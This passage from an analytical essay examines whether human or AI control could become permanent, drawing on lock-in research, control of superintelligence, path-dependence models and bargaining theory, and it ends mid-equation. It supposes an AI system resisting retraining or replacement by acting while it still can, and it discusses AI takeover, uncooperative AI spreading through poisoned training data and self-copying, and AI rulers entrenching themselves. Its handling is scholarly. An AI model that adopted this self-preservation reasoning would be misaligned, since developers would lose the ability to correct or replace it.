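Like AI dominance, human control might be permanent. The same test applies to both: could the arrangement ever end, and could people or AI systems then reverse the change? As before, the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

A common argument says that the two cases are unequal. It has three steps:

1. While people are in control, they can hand power to AI at any time, by choice, by mistake, or under pressure from competitors.
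2. Once people have lost power, they can't take it back.
3. Given enough time, anything that can happen will happen, so human control ends and AI dominance doesn't.

In *On visions of a good future for humanity*, the economist Jakub Growiec (2026) describes such a handover, in which AI might at first leave people free to decide matters it cares little about and narrow that freedom later. The loss of control could start as partial and voluntary, then suddenly become permanent and coercive. Leakage in EleutherAI's model similarly runs only one way, from cooperative to uncooperative work.

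### Testing the steps

People in control can, almost by definition, give it up, because a power they couldn't give away would be a limit on their control. But they might never do so. If a single government or a binding treaty covered the whole world, competition would no longer push anyone to hand over power, though people could still do so by mistake or by choice. Even if a handover always remains possible, it may never happen if its yearly chance falls fast enough.

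The claim that people can't take power back is harder to defend as an absolute, because AI dominance could end in the same three ways as human control. AI systems might return power by choice, lose it by mistake, or weaken each other by competing.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) considers a paperclip-making AI that could switch on a second AI specialised in accumulating power. The second AI would become stronger and give nothing back, so the paperclip AI does better not to switch it on. It would still switch on a research AI, which it could control. The paper concludes that people could then keep control of the paperclip AI too. But if AI systems do reason this way, AI rulers would also be careful about their successors, so their rule would last longer.

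When an AI ruler does fall, another AI may replace it. Suppose human and AI rulers both have a 1% chance of falling each year, and that an AI takes over from a fallen human ruler one time in ten, but a human takes over from a fallen AI ruler only one time in a hundred. Human rule then lasts 1,000 years on average and AI rule 10,000, so in the long run people are in charge about 9% of the time. Neither state is absorbing, but AI rule lasts longer because of who is in a position to take over when a ruler falls.

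*Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses historical analogies to argue that a stronger newcomer usually builds a system that the original inhabitants can't undo. Colonial history only partly supports this. Most colonised countries regained their independence in the twentieth century, after two world wars had weakened the empires. The empires had also relied on local workers and soldiers. People would have neither advantage under an AI ruler that had no powerful rivals and didn't need human labour.

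*Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* argues that lasting human control is the greater risk. (A "corrigible" AI lets people stop and correct it.) Every transfer of power between people is a gamble, and as AI improves, a would-be dictator gains more from seizing control and needs fewer allies. Given enough time, a would-be dictator will almost certainly succeed. The essay's preferred alternative is a sufficiently aligned AI that governs directly, because people would then have to solve the problem only once.

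If each transfer has a 1% chance of producing such a dictator, the total risk passes 20% after 23 transfers. A single attempt to build a good AI ruler might be just as likely to fail. But the essay mentions the usual reply that people have often recovered from dictators, while nobody can recover from a bad AI ruler. A dictator is also human, so the argument about repeated transfers shows only that human control may go badly, not that it ends. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, similarly thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence gives its users, whether or not it escapes their control.

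### How AI could make an institution permanent

People might use AI to prevent a handover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that this would be technically feasible. They assume AGI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and make three claims:

- It will be possible to preserve very detailed descriptions of values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
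- With enough investment, it will be feasible to build AGI-based institutions that very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully, until something external stops them or the values themselves imply that they should stop.
- Such an institution could keep pursuing its aims for millions of years at least, and perhaps for trillions, on two conditions: a large majority of the world's powers, both economic and military, would have to agree to create it, and they would have to give it the means to defend itself against threats from outside.

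These are claims about what is feasible, not about what is likely.

Storage is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of some data has a 1% chance of being wrong when checked, and errors in different copies are independent. Going with the majority gives a wrong result about 0.03% of the time with three copies and 0.001% with five. Keeping copies on different continents also protects against fires and earthquakes, which would damage every copy in one building.

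People can still disagree about what written rules mean. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a goal as one or more digital minds that can judge new cases. Suppose a constitution from 2040 guarantees free elections, and in 2400 somebody proposes letting people vote through software that predicts their choices. The institution would run many fresh copies of the original judge and give them the facts in different orders. If the order changed the verdict, it would suspect that the judges' values were drifting. A sufficiently cautious institution could then choose a safe compromise and keep its judges away from whatever had caused the disagreement, which could include banning some kinds of philosophy.

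To defend itself, the institution would need uncontested military and economic dominance. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. In principle, it could replace the whole population with loyal AI systems, but Finnveden and colleagues think this goes far beyond what stability requires. Less drastically, it could have one loyal AI watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. Finnveden and colleagues report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so by 2032 each watcher might cost $300 to $15,000 a year. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

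The record of past regimes is weaker evidence against this than it seems. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and ended in a foreign invasion, which couldn't happen to a world government. Other regimes fell when their own soldiers joined a coup or let one succeed, and loyal AI soldiers would do neither. The effect of leaders dying is less clear. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, whose full results were still unpublished, suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. If so, AI not ageing may matter less than people expect.

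Finnveden and colleagues are confident that goals could be stored and the institution defended, but less confident that AI systems could be kept loyal to those goals. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't rule out every source of drift. The arrangement could also end if people met a stronger alien civilisation or ran out of usable resources. Setting those two possibilities aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

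Agreement among major powers may be the hardest condition to meet. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could help, because rivals could jointly design systems that enforce a compromise and then give those systems military power. The institution's founders could also start by making it stable enough to last a few decades, then use that time to make it last for centuries. This is one way the hazard rate could fall over time.

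Most of these mechanisms, including backup copies, surveillance and loyal soldiers, would protect an AI ruler that people never wanted just as well as they would protect human control. To keep control, people would also have to solve the alignment problem, that is, make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people fail, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

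### Whether people could control a superintelligence

In *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that meaningful human control over superintelligence is essentially unattainable. People have such control if they can understand an AI system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He expects that on our current path, increasingly autonomous AI will absorb human power instead of adding to it, and he thinks the first developer of a superintelligence wouldn't control it for long, if at all.

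He has three arguments. Control sets people against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy than they are. Even if the AI shared their goals perfectly, the difference in speed and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless. And competition pushes companies and countries to delegate more and to weaken their safeguards.

To illustrate the difference in speed, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the rate of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for her staff, which is more than two weeks. Jack Clark (2025), who works at Anthropic, explains in *Import AI 435* that the staff, without any bad intentions, find ways to route decisions around her so they can get on with their work. He finds this argument quite persuasive.

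One reply is that AI need not be an opponent. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety will depend mostly on whether AI systems are motivated to reject opportunities to go rogue, and less on whether they share people's long-term goals. A civil servant who hates a new law may still enforce it because she thinks officials shouldn't overrule parliament, and an AI could have a similar attitude to human control. The essay adds that the AI's motives have to produce safe behaviour in every dangerous situation it actually meets, which is demanding if a single failure could be permanent.

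AI that wants people to stay in charge would also change the slow executive's position, because her staff would wait for her. Suppose they need ten major decisions from her for every year of their own work, and she takes a day over each. To them, each wait lasts 50 days, so they wait 500 days for every year they work, and the company runs at about 42% of full speed. A rival that never waited would work more than twice as fast. The staff can keep waiting only if there is no such rival or if the same rule binds everyone.

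*AGI and Lock-in* and *Control Inversion* differ most here. Finnveden and colleagues describe a dominant institution with no competitors, which can use slow and expensive safety methods and needs only human-level AI to last. Aguirre describes companies and countries racing to build something far more capable. He accepts that there might be a technical route to controlled superintelligence, in which developers gradually and with extreme care expand formally verified systems, meaning systems mathematically proved to behave as specified. But he thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice. Both papers could therefore be right, since permanent human control might be feasible only in a world that had stopped racing.

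Willing AI doesn't solve every problem. The executive relies on summaries from her staff, who choose which options she sees, however honest they are. She can approve or reject a plan without being able to judge it. The AI would also have to remain willing as it became more capable, and *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* says that few people answer the arguments that aligning a superintelligence would be difficult. Some instead propose getting the necessary technology without building a full superintelligence. That would fit the plan in *AGI and Lock-in*, but it would avoid Aguirre's problem without solving it.

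*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that people can't *fully* control advanced AI. This claim is easier to accept, but it implies less. People have never fully controlled their armies or governments either. To keep a return path, they need enough control to stop an AI system and replace it, even if they can't predict everything it does.

### When AI enforces a human constitution

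Suppose that in 2060 every country agrees on a constitution and gives AI systems the power to enforce it forever. The constitution covers taxes, policing, and who may build what. Three centuries later, everyone alive wants to change the tax system, and the AI systems refuse because the constitution doesn't allow it.

If human power means effective control, this arrangement fits AI dominance better than human control. The people who wrote the rules are dead and nobody alive can affect what happens, so the share of power held by living people is close to zero, however good the constitution is. One could still call it human control, because people wrote the rules and the AI only carries them out. On that reading, human control can be an absorbing state.

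*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* distinguishes corrigible AI from "sovereign" AI, which is meant to be so good that nobody would ever want to stop or redirect it. An AI that enforces a fixed constitution can't be redirected, so it is a sovereign even though its goals came from a human document. According to the article, people probably couldn't build a good sovereign on the first try, or even the thousandth.

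*AGI and Lock-in* also allows for a less rigid institution, which could resist all change except from a few accepted sources, such as democratic votes. It could prevent revolutions and still let people replace its policies. The table compares three versions.

| What the AI enforces | What living people can change | Who is in control | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed constitution | Nothing that the constitution covers | AI, if the constitution covers all important decisions | The AI fails or stops enforcing it |
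| Every valid vote | Everything, including who rules | People | People vote to hand over power, or the AI stops obeying votes |
| Every valid vote except one to give up human control | Everything except that rule | People, within one limit | The AI stops obeying votes or misjudges which votes break the rule |

The fixed constitution can be permanent, but it isn't human control. When the AI enforces every valid vote, people are in control, but they can vote to end the arrangement. Complete human control therefore can't be strictly absorbing, because it includes the power to end that control. It could still last forever if people never used that power.

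The third version is meant to make human control permanent by ruling out one choice, the choice to give up that control. Germany's constitution similarly bars amendments that would abolish its basic democratic principles. But it is hard to decide which votes would give up human control. A vote to make an AI system head of state clearly would. A vote to let AI run the courts might, and so might the last of fifty small votes that each automate one more ministry. An AI judge that decided which votes are barred would have a veto over the most important questions in politics, but if people decide, a majority that wants to hand over power can declare that its plan breaks no rule.

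All three versions also have a weakness that the table doesn't show. The AI has the weapons and does the surveillance, so if it ever stopped obeying votes, people couldn't make it start again. If it obeys every vote, people get what they choose, and their share of power looks close to 1. But by Oberman's measure, which counts only the results people can guarantee whatever the AI does, their power is already close to zero. To pass the return-path test, people would have to keep some means of stopping the enforcer, but a faction that wanted to seize power or hand it to AI could use the same means.

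So any protection against bad changes also makes mistakes harder to correct. If each generation has a 1% chance of voting to give up control, human control has a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations. If an AI enforcer blocks such votes and has only a 0.1% chance of failing per generation, that chance rises to 90%. But suppose the founders also had a 20% chance of entrenching a badly harmful rule. A later generation could repeal the rule under free voting, but the enforcer would preserve it for as long as the enforcer worked.

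Finnveden and colleagues recognise a version of this difficulty in their definition. They count values as locked in when powerful actors are very unlikely to adopt others, whether or not anyone could. They admit that this treats a rash decision that nobody can undo the same as a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind.

Some proposals try to make only the process of revision permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. If a treaty expires after thirty years, people have to agree again to keep it, and a mistake lapses by default. Toby Ord and a co-author have promoted the idea of a "long reflection", which Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes as a stable state in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates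 what the best society would be. Both ideas still need somebody to enforce the rules in the meantime, and an expiry date is of little use if the AI systems enforcing the treaty can ignore it.

### What durable political orders suggest

The best-known evidence that a political order can become permanent comes from rich democracies. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied regimes between 1950 and 1990. No democracy had fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975, which was $6,055 in 1985 dollars. Thirty-two democracies had spent a total of 736 years above that level.

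This record is impressive, but if each of those democracies had a 0.1% chance of falling each year, there would still be a 48% chance that none of them fell. Even at 0.4% a year, the chance would be about 5%.

Carles Boix and Susan Stokes argued in *Endogenous Democratization* (2003) that growth also makes countries more likely to become democratic, which Przeworski and Limongi had doubted. Their argument did not contradict the finding about survival. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), however, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that the link between income and democracy disappeared when they accounted for lasting differences between countries. This suggests that older historical causes may have made some countries both rich and democratic. If so, the wealth that AI produces might do little by itself to protect human control.

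Rich democracies can also decay without a coup. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that rates political systems, classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy in its 2020 report, although the country was far richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Hungary still had a parliament, courts and regular elections, so a researcher who counted only coups would have missed the change.

Older institutions have gone much further in this direction. The Roman Senate continued to meet for centuries after Augustus became emperor, but the emperors controlled the army. In Britain, a bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and few people would expect the government to accept a refusal today. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* applies the same standard to AI and treats people who nominally have control but can't exercise it as having lost it.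 If nobody had used a human veto over AI for a century, it might be no more enforceable than the monarch's.

A power that exists only on paper can occasionally regain some practical force. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who governed Japan from 1603, the emperor had little power, although he formally appointed each shogun. In 1868, opponents of the shogunate overthrew it in the emperor's name, and he returned to the centre of government. They succeeded because several regional domains had their own armies. If people lost power to AI, a surviving parliament or a neglected veto could similarly give them something to rally around, but they would still need some force or resources that the AI didn't control.

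## Measuring how much the starting division of power matters

Suppose very capable AI arrives in one world when humans hold 80% of power, and in another when they hold 60%. The first world has a lasting advantage only if the system has more than one basin of attraction or more than one absorbing state. The worked examples below are again illustrations, not estimates.

In the contest model with m = 0.8 and the usual 5% AI edge, the two worlds reach human shares of 48% and 46% after ten periods, and after twenty they are less than half a percentage point apart. Both approach the same stable mixed state, so the effect of the head start fades. With m = 1.2, starting human shares of 55% and 60% lead to opposite extremes.

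The effect of the starting division can fade slowly. The gap between the two worlds, measured in log-odds, halves about every three periods when m is 0.8, but only every 69 periods when m is 0.99. If a period is a year, people would benefit from a head start all their lives when m is 0.99.

Humans keep whatever share they start with if neither side can take what the other holds, or if m is exactly 1 and both sides are equally efficient. This is similar to how the early draws in Arthur's urn determine the final mixture.

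### Two models that give different answers

In Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, small differences in initial skill or reliance can determine whether a learner ends with full skill or none. In EleutherAI's model, changing only today's uncooperative share or the skill of human monitors leaves the long-run uncooperative share at about 25%.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, feedback between skill and reliance makes an early slip grow, while leakage and correction in EleutherAI's model pull high and low starts towards the same level. EleutherAI's model also has a second basin near full uncooperativeness, far from today's share of 5%. Whether the start matters therefore depends on whether a basin boundary exists and how close the system is to it.

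The boundary also moves as AI improves, and Huang and Vishnoi prove that it eventually reaches every starting mixture of skill and reliance.

A second basin can disappear, as it does in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* when skill changes quickly compared with how fast people switch between working alone and using AI. People who still work alone then stay highly skilled even when most others have adopted AI, so working alone remains appealing and the population no longer tips toward either option.

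### What an extra tenth of power is worth

A random walk can be used to measure how much an initial advantage matters. Suppose power is divided into ten equal parts, and one part changes hands at each step. The walk stops when humans hold all ten parts or none.

If each step is equally likely to go either way, the chance of ending with full human control equals the share of power humans start with. If they start with 60% of the power, the chance is 60%. The table also shows what happens when steps are more likely to go one way than the other.

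| Tenths humans start with | Steps favour neither side | 45% of steps go the human way | 55% of steps go the human way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| 5 | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 6 | 60% | 36% | 81% |
| 7 | 70% | 48% | 87% |
| 9 | 90% | 79% | 97% |

To get the middle column of results, let P(n) be the chance of full human control starting from n tenths. After one step, humans hold n + 1 tenths with a chance of 0.45 and n − 1 with a chance of 0.55, so:

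P(n) = 0.45 P(n + 1) + 0.55 P(n − 1)

Rearranging gives:

P(n + 1) − P(n) = (0.55/0.45) × [P(n) − P(n − 1)]

Each tenth therefore adds 1.22 times as much to the chance of full human control as the one below it. The first adds about 3.5 percentage points, and the last adds 21. When steps favour humans, the pattern reverses and the first tenth adds the most.

Raising humans' starting share of power from six tenths to seven tenths adds about 11.5 percentage points. Humans would gain about the same if they started with six tenths and the chance that each later step shifts power toward them rose from 45% to 47.5%. A government with a limited budget could compare the cost of a larger share at the transition with the cost of slightly better odds at every step afterwards.

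Step size matters too. If power moves in twentieths and 45% of steps still shift it toward humans, humans who start with 60% of the power reach full control 19% of the time, instead of 36% with larger steps. Smaller steps mean more of them, so the bias against humans has a larger cumulative effect. A head start is most valuable when a few large events settle the outcome.

All these figures assume that full human control is permanent. Suppose instead that humans can lose power after gaining all of it, and that a step in their favour at ten tenths leaves them there. AI dominance is then certain from every starting division, and the extra tenth only delays it, from about 46 steps to about 51.

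### Does it matter how a society got there?

Each step of the walk depends only on the current division of power, so a society with six tenths of power has the same prospects whether it has just risen from five tenths or fallen from seven. Bramson reserves the term "path dependence" for cases where the route matters, a narrower usage than in the rest of this text. His measure compares the ordinary chance of each possible next step with its chance given a particular history, squares the differences and adds them up.

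Suppose a society at six tenths has, on average, a 45% chance of gaining the next tenth, but a 60% chance if it has just gained one and a 30% chance if it has just lost one. Either history then scores 0.15² + 0.15², or 0.045. In Bramson's own example, a state has two equally likely exits, and a history that makes one of them certain scores 0.5. He presented this part of his paper as work in progress.

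Real societies probably have this kind of memory. People who have just taken a power grid back from AI have recent practice running it, and have shown others that it can be done. A modeller can allow for this by treating "six tenths and rising" and "six tenths and falling" as separate states.

Bramson also measures "strong path preclusion", which occurs when a step reduces the number of possible final outcomes. In the biased walk, a fall in the human share of power from seven tenths to five tenths cuts the chance of full human control from 48% to 27%, but it doesn't count as strong path preclusion because both final outcomes are still possible. A society that waited for strong path preclusion before responding to a loss of power would act far too late.

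### How starting strengths select a type of state

Political economists have studied a similar question about governments and citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive*, model a contest between an elite that controls the state and the rest of society. Each side invests in its own capacity. The elite's capacity includes things like tax offices and police, while society's is its ability to organise and act together. Either side's capacity declines unless that side keeps investing.

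Two assumptions produce the result. The first is that extra capacity is most useful when the sides are evenly matched, because it is then most likely to change who wins. The second is that capacity is harder to build from a low base, because a first tax office or union needs people and rules that don't exist yet.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model has three stable outcomes, and the starting strengths of the elite and society determine which one a country reaches. If the elite starts far ahead, society gives up investing and the state becomes despotic. If society starts far ahead, the state stays weak. If they start closer together, each keeps investing to match the other and both end up strong, an outcome the model calls an inclusive state.

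A small numerical example shows how the same event can have opposite effects. Each side's capacity ranges from 0 to 1 and grows at a rate of 0.6 minus the gap between the two sides. If a side's capacity is below 0.3, its growth rate drops by the shortfall, but neither side's capacity falls faster than 0.1 per unit of time. In this example, a war adds 0.2 to the state's capacity in each of three countries.

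| Society's capacity | State's capacity before the war | After the war | Outcome without the war | Outcome with the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Weak | Inclusive |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Inclusive | Despotic |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Weak | Weak |

In this version, the state ends with a capacity of 1 if it is inclusive but only 0.6 if it is despotic, because a ruler with no opposition has less reason to keep building capacity. Acemoglu and Robinson reach the same surprising conclusion in the general case.

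They match the three rows to Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro. The threat from the Habsburgs pushed the Swiss cantons, which already had strong local assemblies, to form a common government. In Prussia, the Thirty Years War gave the ruler a reason to build an army, and he used the army to sideline the assemblies that had controlled his taxes. Montenegro fought the Ottomans continually, but its clans refused to accept a state. When its prince tried to raise taxes in 1853, the clans revolted.

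The evidence is suggestive at best. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that Swiss taxes were about 10% of national income in 1860, compared with 5% in Prussia, but they found no historical totals for the cantons and inferred them partly from much later data. They also describe the starting differences, around 1600, as small. The Swiss had been effectively independent for a century by then, so some of what Acemoglu and Robinson count as the starting point was already part of the outcome.

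The outcome no longer depends on starting strengths if both sides are patient enough. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that the inclusive state is then the only stable outcome, because each side will invest now for a distant benefit.

### Critical junctures and the Black Death

A critical juncture is a major event that upsets the existing balance of power, so that small differences between societies can send them in different directions. The commentary *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025) calls such junctures an important theme in the work of Acemoglu and his co-authors. Their best-known example is the Black Death, which comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's 2012 book *Why Nations Fail*.

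The plague reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and a half of the people in many regions. Labour became scarce, which should have helped peasants everywhere. In England, Parliament tried to hold wages down with the Statute of Labourers in 1351, but wages rose anyway and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. In much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually tied peasants to the land and demanded more unpaid work. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the split to modest differences that predated the plague. Eastern lords were somewhat better organised and held larger estates, and eastern towns were weaker.

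The historian Robert Brenner had used the same contrast in 1976 to argue that a fall in population can't explain what happened without the balance of power between lords and peasants. Other historians have raised three difficulties:

- Eastern lords imposed the heaviest labour duties mostly in the sixteenth century, when they could sell grain to western cities. The split may owe more to this trade than to the plague.
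- The plague may not have hit both regions equally. In 2022, Adam Izdebski and colleagues used ancient pollen to trace changes in farming, and found sharp declines in parts of western Europe but continued growth in much of Poland.
- Markus Cerman argued that the contrast itself is exaggerated, since many eastern villagers kept secure rights to their land.

The first two weaken the example most, because it depends on both regions having received roughly the same shock. It still illustrates reasonably well how a change in the value of labour can have different political effects in different places. AI would instead lower that value, by making labour abundant.

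### The narrow corridor and AGI

Acemoglu and Robinson call the range in which state and society balance each other the "narrow corridor". In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect AGI to push this balance in two directions. Governments could use AGI to watch and control their citizens, which would lead towards a "despotic Leviathan". If companies, groups and individuals also had it, they might become too powerful for a government to regulate, which would lead towards an "absent Leviathan".

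Bullock and colleagues call free societies a "meta-stable social equilibrium" that depends on particular historical and technological conditions. Such an equilibrium can recover from small disturbances, but a somewhat larger one in either direction can end it. They cite work suggesting that factory employment once helped democracy, because large numbers of workers in one place were easier to mobilise and harder to suppress. Early twentieth-century governments responded with social insurance and collective bargaining. Free societies may need different supports if factories and offices no longer employ many people.

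They don't estimate how wide the corridor is or where any country stands in it. The model of state types suggests that both matter a great deal. AI that strengthens the government might help a country whose state can barely collect taxes but push a more balanced country into despotism. Advice about adopting AI in government should therefore differ between countries.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that writers on the long-term future make the path to a good outcome look too narrow. They think these writers underestimate the role of markets and democracy in getting liberal societies past similar predicted crises. If they are right, the basin of attraction around a mixed state is wide, and a modest error at the transition would be corrected later. History supports this only partly, because past governments needed the work and taxes of the people demanding correction.

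### Persistent path-dependence

Some philosophers object more broadly to caring about the starting point, because they think the effects of almost anything people do now will eventually fade, with human extinction as the exception. William MacAskill disagrees in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He also points out that AI takeover is a problem for anyone who accepts the objection, because an AI civilisation would probably continue after humans lost power. Preventing a takeover would then be valuable only if one can judge that a human future would be better.

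He calls an effect persistently path-dependent if it meets three conditions:

- It could easily have failed to happen if history had gone differently.
- It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
- It changes how good we should expect the future to be, even very far ahead.

Unlike Bramson's definition, this concerns how long an effect lasts and how much it matters, and it doesn't require what happens next to depend on the route the system took to its current state.

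MacAskill describes two groups of mechanisms. The first would give people more control over what comes after them. They might set up institutions enforced by AGI, live indefinitely, choose the preferences of the next generation, or alter their own minds so that a belief could never change. Most future beings will probably be AI systems that somebody designed, and a ruler who designed them to be loyal would not need to watch them. The second group would remove things that have upset past plans. A civilisation that had invented nearly everything would face no disruptive new technology. A world power would have no rivals, and if defence became much easier than attack, even weak groups could keep what they held.

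Space settlement combines several of these. As in Davidson's argument about unclaimed resources, an early lead could become permanent if star systems are easy to defend. Allocating star systems by "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

MacAskill prefers his term to "lock-in" because the latter suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases he most wants to include, the people in power could change course at any time but never do. Defining lock-in as a state that persists doesn't work well either. If the United States or China became dominant, its government might change many times, but which country had won could still affect the whole future. He thinks the best definition is Finnveden and colleagues', which refers to a large drop in uncertainty about how things will turn out. On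 that definition, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and each is equally likely now. The variance would fall by a third if, by 2100, an observer could give one outcome a 79% chance and the other 21%.

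MacAskill isn't confident that the necessary events will happen. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the paper, gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself extremely fast, will start within ten years. A reader asked there what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions had conflicting values. They might compete and evolve, and then the future would be no more settled than the course of evolution. MacAskill's argument about defence covers this case only if defence does become as easy as he suggests.

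MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process that Finnveden and colleagues also describe, in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. Longer periods alone aren't enough to make the government permanent. If each period has a 10% chance of failure, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten of them, which takes 10,230 years, and no chance of lasting for ever. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

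### Which starting allocations to measure

"Power at the transition" covers several things that people could divide differently. The table lists four that might matter.

| What people divide | Why a head start could last | Why it could fade | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Owners can rent it out and buy more | Chips become outdated within years | How often the largest owners change between generations of chips |
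| Weapons | Holders can protect whatever else they have | New weapons can make old ones useless | Whether weaker defenders hold out in realistic exercises |
| Legal authority | Courts enforce it and others plan around it | Nobody enforces it once that becomes expensive | Whether companies obey orders that lose them money |
| Training of successor systems | Each generation can pass on its tendencies | People may find and correct those tendencies | Whether a known tendency grows or shrinks over several generations |

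One way to rank allocations is by whether they change only the starting position or also the odds of later steps. A stock of chips mainly changes the starting position. If it loses a quarter of its value each year, only about 6% is left after ten years, so the owner keeps the lead only by reinvesting. A right to approve every new AI model also changes the odds of later steps, because people can use it again at each generation.

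EleutherAI recommends estimating "reproduction numbers" for uncooperative behaviour in the training of successors, meaning how much later uncooperative behaviour each instance causes. The routes to check include poisoned training data and AI systems that copy themselves. If 5% of work is uncooperative at the start, the share after ten generations is 13% with a reproduction number of 1.1 per generation and 0.5% with a reproduction number of 0.8. Small differences in the starting share matter much more when the number is 1.1.

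Control over training is probably among the most important powers to hold at the start, because whoever has it can influence both the first systems and the rules for building later ones. But since the effect of the starting share fades over time in EleutherAI's model, the authority to keep inspecting and retraining later systems may matter more than an unusually cooperative first generation.

Researchers could test this by changing each allocation in the same model by an amount that takes the same resources to achieve, then comparing the long-run results. They would also need to repeat the comparison in different models, because an allocation that determines the outcome in a model with two basins of attraction may have no lasting effect in a model with one.

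## Adding actors who look ahead

In most of the models so far, people and AI systems react only to the present. Learners delegate because the AI performs better today, and each side of a contest uses the resources it currently has. But people also read forecasts, and capable AI systems will presumably make their own. If they act on these forecasts, changes in the human share depend partly on what they expect it to become, so a basin of attraction calculated without foresight may be wrong. The worked examples below are again illustrations, not estimates.

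In the contest model with m = 1.2 and a 5% AI edge, the basin boundary is at a human share of 56%, so humans who start at 50% lose nearly everything. Suppose they can make a costly effort, such as training people to run power grids without AI, that raises their odds by 10% in every period they keep it up. The boundary then moves down to 44%, and humans at 50% recover. But they have to start before the fall in their share looks alarming. If they wait three periods, their share is about 46% and the effort works. If they wait four, their share is 43.5% and the same effort only slows the loss.

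AI systems can look ahead too. If they respond with an equal effort of their own, the boundary returns to 56%.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Jedlička points out that the idea of a "technological singularity" could defeat itself by mobilising people to prevent one. A forecast could also fulfil itself if nobody resists because everyone expects everyone else to give in. The same starting share of power can then lead to either outcome, so the modeller has to specify what people expect as well as how much power they have.

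### Why a declining side may fight early

War destroys things both sides want, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states fight anyway. One of his answers is a commitment problem. A side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, because nobody could hold it to the promise.

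Suppose two sides divide an output of 1 per period, and each period's output is worth 90% as much to them as the previous period's, so all present and future output is worth 10. A war permanently destroys 20% of it, and the winner takes the rest. If the declining side has a 70% chance of winning now, fighting is worth 0.7 × 8, or 5.6, to it.

In Fearon's model, the rising side sets the terms in every period. The most it can offer now is all of this period's output, which is 1. From the next period onwards, it will concede only what the declining side could get by fighting at that point. If the declining side's chance of winning will then be q, this is worth 8q next period, or 7.2q today. Peace therefore requires:

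1 + 7.2q ≥ 5.6

So q must be at least 64%. If the declining side expects its chance of winning to fall to 60%, it does better to fight now, even though both sides agree about how strong they are and neither has hidden motives.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would not have been credible, because once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy there. Fearon doesn't think this reasoning caused the war by itself, but it may have made German leaders more willing to risk one.

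If humans are the declining side, fighting might mean shutting down AI systems on a large scale while that is still possible. Humans might do this even if they expected AI to treat them well at first. An AI system could also be the declining side. If it expects its developers to retrain or replace it next year, its best chance to resist may be now.

### Who sets the terms

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds the same mechanism in several other models of politics. In one, a poor majority wants to prevent a coup by promising the rich low taxes. But the rich can threaten a coup only during a crisis, and the majority will have no reason to keep taxes low once the crisis ends, so the rich stage a coup while they can.

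*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition under which bargaining breaks down, which is that one side's power grows by more in a single period than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. In the example, fighting is worth 5.6 to the declining side and 2.4 to the rising side, a total of 8 out of 10, so avoiding a fight would save 2.

In Powell's version of the war model, the declining side makes the offers and keeps these savings. Peace from the next period onwards is then worth 2 + 8q to it instead of 8q, and peace now requires:

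1 + 0.9(2 + 8q) ≥ 5.6

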